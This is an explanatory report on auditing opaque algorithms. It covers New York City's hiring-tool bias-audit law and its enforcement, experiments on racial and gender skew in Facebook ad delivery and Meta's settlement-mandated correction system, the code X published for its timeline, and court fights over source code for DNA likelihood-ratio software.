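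The students found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but this does not show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, emailed notices to candidates, or posted everything on a page that the students missed. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that complied but could not calculate a violation rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

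Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $547,500 under Local Law 144. A published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs much more. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

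Such selection would make the published audits look better than hiring tools in general. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later reported that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. The two results may be consistent, because the 53% is a share of audits, not of individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are spread randomly across reports, the chance that a report of that size has at least one is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%.

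### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of those calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

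Even a perfect hotline would probably bring in few complaints, because candidates who receive no notice cannot know that software screened their applications. Those who suspect it cannot find out how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because the 32 names came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had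 published audits. The sample therefore excluded employers that had published nothing.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, improve tracking, get technical advice from the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the concessions because non-compliant employers are hardest to detect when nobody complains about them.

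The department's position may have changed since then. In autumn 2026 its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

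A City Council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement actions on AI. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city's inventory of its agencies' algorithms relies on agencies to report their own tools.

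### The case for the law

Before Local Law 144, employers had no duty to publish any of these figures. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation and an example of cities acting when Congress has not. The audits provide some information about tools whose vendors would never release their code. Employers have published many unflattering results.

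Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it is most likely to work inside companies. To commission an audit, an employer has to find out which tools it uses, measure what they do and ask whether it needs them. The employer that stopped using them in New York City is some evidence that this happens. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the people who replace the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

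There are also reasons not to set a pass mark. With a strict floor of 0.8, the CV-screening tool in the city's example would fail because of one applicant out of 2,571, unless the auditor used the 2% exclusion. A floor would also give employers a stronger reason to choose favourable data, which the present rules leave them plenty of room to do. Wright and colleagues would still prefer a floor, even an arbitrary one, because under the current law an employer with a bad ratio takes a smaller legal risk by hiding it than by publishing it. That argument is persuasive only if the city can detect missing audits, which it has hardly tried to do so far.

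Two other proposals would help with or without a floor. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their purpose, so any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, no matter how little weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit and a version number with the city before using a tool, and would have the city publish every audit in one place. Officials could then look for employers using tools without a registered audit, instead of waiting for rejected applicants to complain through 311.

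## Housing advertisements on Facebook, and what the published code of X adds

Local Law 144 covers software that ranks people who have already applied for a job, but not the software that determines who sees the job ad. On Facebook this is the ad delivery system, whose code the company keeps secret. In 2019, researchers bought ads as ordinary customers and requested the same audience for every ad, but found that the system showed the job and housing ads to audiences of very different racial make-up. In 2022, the US government reached a settlement that required Meta, Facebook's owner, to reduce such differences in housing ads and report the results every four months. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that selects posts for its users, which makes it a useful comparison.

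### How researchers tested Facebook's ad delivery

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults in the United States, but a budget of $20 is enough to reach only a tiny part of it, and Facebook chooses which part. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers whose target audience includes that user. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also scores the quality of each ad and predicts how likely the user is to respond to it.

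Critics of Facebook's housing ads had mostly focused on targeting. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude users with certain "ethnic affinities" from housing ads. In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of discriminating through delivery as well, and the company replied that the department had no evidence. Less than a week later, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) presented evidence of discrimination in delivery.

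The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, using a version of the paired-input design. The ads in each experiment ran at the same time and differed only in the feature under study, such as the picture or the budget. When two ads with the same budget and target audience face the same competition from other advertisers, a difference in who sees them must come from how Facebook handles their content.

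Facebook told advertisers how many men and women an ad had reached, but not the race of the people who saw it. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's race. They uploaded a list of white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington, and an equal number of Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook reported where an ad's viewers lived, so a viewer in Charlotte was almost certainly one of the Black voters on the list. The researchers ran each housing ad again with the areas swapped, in case tastes in housing differed by area. About 10% of deliveries fell outside all these areas and gave no information about race.

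### Separating Facebook's choices from everyone else's

An uneven audience could have resulted from other advertisers' bids or from users' reactions to the ad, and not from any judgment by Facebook.

Other advertisers do affect who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men with the smallest budgets and less than 45% men with the largest. This is probably because more advertisers compete to reach women, so ads with small budgets lose those auctions. An employer with little money could therefore reach mostly men without intending to. The researchers kept the budget constant in their other experiments to remove this effect.

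With equal budgets, an ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% men, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When the ads contained only the link, with no picture, headline or text, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad.

The imbalance was there from the start of the run, before many people could have reacted, so Facebook was probably not adjusting to women ignoring the bodybuilding ad. In another run the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither sex had significantly changed how often it clicked.

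The researchers then made pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but still contained the original image data. Across all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects and about 45% men for those with stereotypically female subjects, much like the audiences for the visible versions. Users couldn't have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly.

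This rules out users' reactions to these ads as the cause, but not their earlier habits. Facebook uses records of how people responded to past ads to predict who will respond to new ones, so its system may associate weights and dumbbells with men because men clicked on ads showing them before. Users' habits would then be part of the explanation, but Facebook still chose to act on them, and the advertiser had no say in that choice.

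For bodybuilding and cosmetics, this may be harmless. Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to the same target audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached more than 90% men and more than 70% white users. Ads for janitors reached more than 65% women and more than 75% Black users. The housing ads showed little difference by sex, but their audiences ranged from an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals to 49% white for cheap houses for sale. The evidence of bias is this gap between two housing ads that ran at the same time. An ad linking to Google, which ran alongside them, had an audience similar to that of the luxury rentals, so the 27% alone is not evidence of bias against white users, who may just have been on Facebook less that day.

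The researchers couldn't identify which features of the housing ads caused the gap. They had tested only their own ads, so they also couldn't say how Facebook delivers housing ads in general. They left it to lawyers to decide whether a skewed audience amounts to illegal discrimination.

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and settled the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first case in which the federal government challenged algorithmic bias under that law. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers, and to build a Variance Reduction System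 (VRS).

The VRS compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. It counts impressions, meaning single displays of an ad, and works in four steps:

1. Meta takes a sample of the eligible audience, which consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad in the past 30 days. It works out each group's share of all the ads that these users saw.
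2. Once the ad is running, Meta works out each group's share of that ad's impressions.
3. It calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares.
4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together, and then measures again.

Suppose women received 55% of all the ads the eligible audience saw last month, but 70% of the impressions of a new housing ad. The variance is ½ × (|0.55 − 0.70| + |0.45 − 0.30|) = 0.15, or 15%. To remove it, Meta would have to shift 15% of the ad's impressions from women to men.

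Meta uses the sex that people state in their profiles. It doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surname and area of residence, using census statistics. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The software that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race.

Meta has to bring only some of its housing ads within the limits. In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on coverage targets, which set the percentage of these ads that must have a variance of no more than 10% and the percentage that must have a variance of no more than 5%. The table shows these targets and the coverage Meta reported for May to August 2024, as given in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

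| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Reported | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The outside reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a file of the impressions for each housing ad, totaled by group. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals and got the same figures Meta had reported. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves.

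Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it invented a set of users and ads to test the earlier steps, including the sampling and the estimates of race. It found that coverage changed with the probability Meta required before assigning a user to a racial group. It accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because this is common in research and regulation. It also found that some samples were too small and that Meta's totals left out some impressions, but calculated that neither problem was large enough to turn a pass into a failure.

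The settlement let the reviewer, Guidehouse, request any information "necessary to verify compliance" with the targets. If Meta refused and talks failed, the Justice Department and Meta had to take the dispute to the court. This is a stronger right than New York's bias auditors have, but it applied only to the targets, so Guidehouse had no reason to ask whether more people were seeing housing ads or what the correction cost advertisers.

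### Whether meeting the targets met the aim

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined both matters without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Their team included Korolova, who had worked on the 2019 study. They ran two copies of each ad and declared only one to be a housing ad, which turns the VRS on. Running a real housing ad without the declaration would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, including golf, a hair product for Black women, university courses and insurance. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Half of the 36 pairs were for race and half for sex.

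The system reduced racial differences. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 undeclared ads, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it as the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS on. Those ads therefore look close to the baseline partly because they were used to calculate it. But the golf ad and the hair-product ad would not have had such similar audiences unless the VRS had a large effect.

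Ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. These are nearly the same result, because reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%. The researchers had sent the two copies of each ad to different random samples of voters so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. The copies in a pair may therefore have faced different levels of competition, though most of this should even out over 36 pairs.

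An advertiser might accept a 12% higher price for a fair audience, but the hair-product ad suggests that users may not gain much from it. In four of its six pairs, both groups compared (Black and white users, or women and men) saw less of the ad when the system was on. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", which means achieving equality by giving the favoured group less without giving the other group more. The Fair Housing Act case was about unequal delivery, so a smaller but more even audience answers the government's complaint, although it does not help a Black family that still hasn't seen the ad.

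The targets also allow an ad to count as perfectly balanced if 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times, because the VRS counts impressions and not people. Large and small campaigns count equally towards coverage, so with a target of 81%, Meta may exceed the limit on 19% of ads, whatever their size. Among nearly 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore in theory meet its target while leaving most impressions uncorrected.

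They had no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the set that also includes smaller ads. But a cut-off of 1,000 does not separate a modest campaign from one with a million impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for small and large advertisers.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 into four budgets of $5 and running a separate campaign for each group: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single campaign with the VRS. Few advertisers know their audience's race, as the researchers did from voter records, but Meta could split budgets itself using the estimates it already makes. The loss of reach therefore seems to come from Meta's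 design and not from the goal of a balanced audience.

Meta has also extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, presents this as another important step for fairness. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Its audience was 43–44% Black when it ran as a housing ad, 55–60% as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no label. In this test of only one ad, with three audiences for each label, the voluntary job and credit version changed the audience's racial makeup much less than the housing version, which a court could enforce.

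The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the Clearinghouse's record of the docket showed neither an extension nor an early termination. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, which verified compliance each time. The last report covers the summer of 2024, so the public record contains little about the final two years. Unless the parties extended the agreement, it no longer obliges Meta to run the VRS or report on it. Anyone can test whether the system still works by buying pairs of ads and repeating the 2025 experiment.

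### What the published code of X revealed

X, by contrast, has voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines, first in 2023 and then in a major update in 2025. It said in 2023 that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) reported in November how far this was true. The release has about 615,000 lines of code, so they didn't read it from beginning to end. They started with the part that assembles the For You timeline and traced each step back to the code and data behind it. They also checked that the current timeline could reach each component. X had left old code in place, so a reader who skipped this check could have reported on mechanisms that X had already abandoned. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in files that the 2025 timeline no longer uses.

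X's published code shows that the main ranking pipeline drops every post older than 48 hours. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four when ranking posts for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had either disappeared or remained only in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still takes the author's checkmark status as an input.

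Readers of the published code cannot tell how much the checkmark counts, because the release does not include the model that predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to each post. X combines these predictions using 30 weights, all of which are zero in the published code. Weights of zero would give every post the same score, so X must set the real values elsewhere.

Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where working code depends on something that X did not publish. Several involve Grok, X's own language model, which labels posts as, for example, spam or low quality. In the published code, filters can remove posts because of these labels, but the release does not include Grok's instructions or define "low quality". The Grok labels are off by default in the published code, and the setting X uses is not public. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

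X has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, since spammers would study the filters to get around them. But the missing parts determine which posts users see, and reading more of the public code would not reveal them.

Reading the code did reveal that Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the code can also record how many posts with each label a user has seen, together with the user's ID. Output testing almost certainly would have missed this because the label appears not to affect the timeline, but people may still reasonably object to a company keeping such a record.

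Ali and colleagues, by contrast, could measure how much a picture changed an ad's audience but could say little about how Facebook's classifier worked. Bekavac and Mayer suggest combining the two approaches. To measure how much a checkmark changes a post's score, a researcher could run another paired test, this time inside X's own system, by asking the company for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark input switched on and off.

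### Legal barriers and the EU's right of access

Outsiders who run such tests depend heavily on what companies and the law allow. Most platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which many audits need. In the United States, researchers also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Alan Mislove, who worked on the 2019 Facebook study, was among the researchers who challenged the Act in court, because he planned to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. In March 2020 a federal court held that breaking a site's terms in this way would not violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

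These rulings greatly reduced the risk of prosecution, but a platform can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political ads from volunteers through a browser add-on. The company cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Samuel Levine, then a senior official at the commission, replied that the settlement did not bar good-faith research.

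Companies can also withdraw the tools researchers use. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to follow how posts spread. Ad experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher is a paying customer with a real account. But the test for race works only while Meta reports where an ad's viewers live, and only in the few states whose voter records include race.

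Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to obtain unpublished data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must need the data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply through a national regulator, which is Ireland's for both Meta and X. The detailed procedure took effect only in October 2025. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing the data over would endanger security or trade secrets.

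A separate part of the article gives researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was obstructing such research, partly through terms of service that barred researchers from collecting public posts themselves. The others concerned its advertisement register and the misleading design of its paid checkmark.

Article 40 does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer think that nothing in it excludes code. They offer their 13 gaps as a list of things to request, including the real values of the 30 weights. Regulators have a clearer power to require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommendation system. Both powers are for studying risks within the EU, so neither would help someone find out how Meta delivers housing ads in North Carolina.

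## DNA software in criminal courts: validation tests or source code

Researchers who want to see the unpublished parts of X's code have to persuade the company or a regulator. A defendant in a criminal trial can ask the judge to order disclosure, and several in the United States have asked for the code of programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. The makers answer that tests on samples of known origin show how well their programs work. Defence lawyers and software engineers think such tests can miss faults that a reader of the code would find. Some American courts have ordered disclosure and others have refused.

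### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Laboratories identify people by a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has two alleles, or variants, one from each parent. Analysts label each allele by how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats in it. A sample from one person shows no more than two alleles per locus, so an analyst can compare it with a suspect's profile by eye. A sample from a gun that several people have handled may show five or six. When a sample contains very little DNA, some alleles fail to appear, which analysts call drop-out. Stray DNA can add an allele, and copying the DNA for analysis creates small false peaks next to the real ones in the results.

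Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model of these effects to calculate a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the laboratory's results if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by their probability if an unrelated person did instead.

Suppose a stain contains DNA from the victim and one other person. At one locus the victim has alleles 12 and 14, and the stain shows 12, 14 and 16. The suspect has 14 and 16. If no alleles drop out, the suspect's DNA would produce exactly this result, so the first probability is 1. Another person would produce it only by having at least one 16 and nothing other than 12, 14 or 16. If those alleles have frequencies of 10%, 20% and 10% in the population, the share of people who fit is

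0.1² + 2(0.1 × 0.1) + 2(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.07,

and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.07, or about 14. The software multiplies the ratios for separate loci, so ten loci like this one would give about 350 billion.

The odds that the suspect left the DNA depend on the other evidence as well as the ratio. If, on the other evidence, a million people including the suspect are equally likely to have left it, a ratio of 1,000 still leaves the odds at about 1,000 to 1 against the suspect having left it. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

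Now suppose the suspect has 16 and 18 instead. The stain shows no 18, so a simple comparison would exclude the suspect. A probabilistic program instead accounts for the chance that the 18 dropped out. If each of the unknown person's alleles has a chance *d* of dropping out, the suspect's DNA would produce the result with probability *d*(1 − *d*). Allowing for drop-out also means that more strangers could fit, since they too may have an allele that failed to appear.

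| Assumed chance of drop-out | Probability if the suspect contributed | Probability if a stranger did | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0706 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0747 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0675 | 3.7 |

The stain and the suspect are the same in every row. Only the assumption about drop-out differs, and changing it turns evidence in the suspect's favour into evidence against the suspect.

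### The case for testing and the case for the code

Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and created its program TrueAllele, said in an interview reported on the company's website that nobody needs the source code to test the program's accuracy. A laboratory can mix the DNA of known people, run the program and count how often it wrongly includes or excludes someone. A person who had read all the code would still need those tests to learn the error rate. Perlin estimated that reading TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

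The test results look good. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a federal appeal about DNA on a gun, Judge Bove (2026) cites a study that Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. The study found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and Perlin put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%.

The fullest case for examining the source code is in the briefs summarised in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, argued that the validation studies had tested relatively few samples, and that correct answers on those do not rule out wrong answers on others. A program with a low average error rate could still be wrong about a defendant whose sample triggers a rare fault. Current or former Cybergenetics employees, or law enforcement agencies, had taken part in 35 of the 36 validation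 studies before the court. Upturn, an organisation concerned with justice in the use of technology, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every study the company and the state had cited.

### The hidden function in New York's program

New York City's medical examiner built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). According to ProPublica, the office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until phasing it out in 2017, and for years successfully opposed defence requests for the code. In July 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant to a hearing on the program's reliability and let the defence examine it under a protective order, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. The defendant, Kevin Johnson, had been staying in an apartment where police found two guns. FST had produced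 a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other.

Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found a function that discarded data in some circumstances. The project page *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* says the function conflicted with the method the laboratory had described in testimony and peer-reviewed papers. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* adds that it could drop evidence that might have helped the defence. In the drop-out example, a locus with a ratio of 0.14 counts in the suspect's favour, and a program that ignored it would report an overall ratio seven times as high.

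The laboratory had changed FST after validating it, as indicated by the title of a 2019 conference paper by Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*. Running the old validation samples through the new version might have shown that some ratios had changed. Adams had to read the code to learn why, and to learn that the laboratory's witnesses were describing a method the program did not fully follow.

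The general counsel of the medical examiner's office told the judge in October 2017 that the office stood behind the science and would continue to defend FST, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). Caproni made the code public that month. The hidden function is strong evidence that the laboratory's account of FST was incomplete, but it does not show how many of the 1,350 results were misleading.

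### The Queensland fault in STRmix

Analysts in Queensland noticed a coding fault in STRmix, a program developed by public forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia, while they were using it. Queensland Health reported the fault to the developers in December 2014. According to STRmix (2016), it affected only mixtures that analysts had treated as coming from three or four people, one of them known, and only when an unknown contributor could have the same profile as the known one. The developers had thought this combination unlikely and had not specifically tested it, according to STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*.

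Briefs in the Pickett case cited an Australian newspaper report that the fault affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland and that 24 needed new likelihood ratios. STRmix (2021) replies that the changes were minor, affected only some of the 60 cases and reached the parties before the court hearings. Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion, so some of the 24 reissued statements gave the same figure as before.

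In South Australia, a review of about 17,000 calculations found 15 in which the corrected ratio was better for the defendant. The laboratory reissued statements covering six of them. The largest change was from about 13 million to 500,000, which is still strong evidence. In another calculation, the ratio fell from 2 to 1, so weak evidence against the defendant became no evidence.

Validation missed this fault, but outside readers of STRmix's code have done no better. They had inspected it three times by 2021, and the developers say that no inspection found a fault that affected performance, although some faults were present. Of the 14 faults known by then, odd results in use revealed three. Users and developers found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. This check requires the published formulas and the program's intermediate results,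 but not its code.

This is the developers' own account, though they have published an unusually detailed list of their mistakes, which had grown to 15 entries by May 2024. One fault occurred when a counter passed 2,147,483,647, the largest number it could hold. The developers fixed it in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

### What the court ordered in *State v. Pickett*

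In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Conventional DNA analysis linked Corey Pickett to a ski mask that police found along his path. The samples from the guns were too poor for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software also linked him to a revolver.

Cybergenetics was willing to show the code to a defence expert if the expert worked under video surveillance, took notes only by hand and accepted an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Adams, whom the defence had hired, objected that he also needed to run the code and consult specialists in other fields.

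In February 2021 the appeal court ordered access, under a protective order, to the source code and its development records, including bug reports and change logs. Defendants must first show a particular need. In deciding whether they have, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property and any other relevant facts.

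The court relied on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which had called for independent evaluation of both whether a program's method is scientifically valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. The judges found that nobody had independently examined whether TrueAllele's software carries out its method correctly. FST supports their concern, because its code departed from its published method. Their other main example, STRmix, is weaker. They wrote that analysts discovered its errors after its makers were forced to reveal the code, but the developers say that Queensland's analysts found the fault during ordinary use.

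The decision concerned access to evidence. It did not find TrueAllele unreliable.

### Two programs and one sample

William Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele were used to analyse the same item. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA to it. The likelihood ratio was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the reference population. Thompson concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

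Cybergenetics (2023) replies that both programs were right, and that TrueAllele used all the data while STRmix used only about 10%. The company also points out that the prosecution had hired Thompson, in a case where TrueAllele's result helped the defence. But if both answers are right, a jury that hears only one cannot tell how much the number depends on the choice of program.

Testing cannot easily settle the disagreement. A laboratory that mixes DNA from known people knows who contributed, but not what the ratio should be. In the drop-out example, a tester who knew that the suspect had contributed would count both 1.2 and 3.7 as correct, since both are above 1. Over ten such loci, these ratios multiply to about 6 and 490,000.

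Known samples do allow one check on the size of the ratios. Let P₁(e) be the probability of a result e if a person contributed, and P₂(e) its probability if the person did not. Among non-contributors, the average ratio is

Σ P₂(e) × P₁(e)/P₂(e) = Σ P₁(e) = 1.

If the program's probabilities are right, non-contributors' scores average no more than 1, so on average no more than one in 1,000 of them can score 1,000 or higher. A program that gives them such scores more often is overstating the evidence.

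In the Anderson case, the government offered the defence a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the case and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory. Comparing those 27,000 with the mixture from the gun would have tested the program on the disputed sample itself. If far more than 27 had scored above 1,000, the defence would have had a strong argument. But even if none had scored above 1, the 3/n rule would only have put the false-positive rate below about one in 9,000. TrueAllele's ratio for Hunter Anderson was 11.5 trillion, and Perlin estimated the chance of error at one in 146 trillion. Nobody can check an error rate that low by counting mistakes, so his estimate has to rest on the statistical model.

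### The range of samples that validation covers

Error rates also depend on the sample. A program that handles two people's DNA well may do badly with four, especially if one of them left only a trace. Murphy (2024) reports that Cybergenetics claims TrueAllele can handle any number of contributors, while scientific bodies consider no such program reliable beyond three. The company has since had some support in court, where Bove cites a peer-reviewed study of mixtures from up to ten people. Perlin helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies in that case. Anonymous reviewers independently checked the papers, but this is a weaker check than an independent test of the program.

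Official standards largely let laboratories set the limits on how the software is used. Judge Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, describes a national standard from 2020 that requires two rounds of validation, one by the developer and one by each laboratory. The laboratory must use samples of known origin that resemble its casework, and may not go beyond the range the developer tested. The standard sets no minimum score, and the laboratory's technical leader decides whether the results are good enough. Separate guidelines from a working group of government scientists are formally voluntary, but laboratories must follow them to use the FBI's national DNA database. Auditors check whether laboratories follow these rules, which is different from an authority approving the software for a stated range of samples.

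Caneiro was accused of murdering four members of a family, and a private laboratory, Bode, had used STRmix on some of the evidence. In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, his lawyer, Lerer (2025), argued that Bode's validation of the program included only two samples in which the smallest contributor supplied 25 picograms (trillionths of a gram) and 5% of the DNA, and none below either figure. Some samples in the case were close to or below those limits. Lerer also argued that Bode had not tested mixtures from relatives, who share many alleles, so the program might include someone as a contributor because a sibling touched the object.

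After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux admitted the evidence. He found that none of the samples was beyond STRmix's capabilities and left the weaker ones to be challenged in cross-examination. He also noted that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review of the program essential, but none had completed one for the hearing. Lerer had argued that their access was limited and that a defendant's code review could never replace full independent verification.

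Another judge gave the limits more weight. In a 2025 federal case in New York, the court excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. The court cited gaps in the laboratory's capability and the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. The government appealed.

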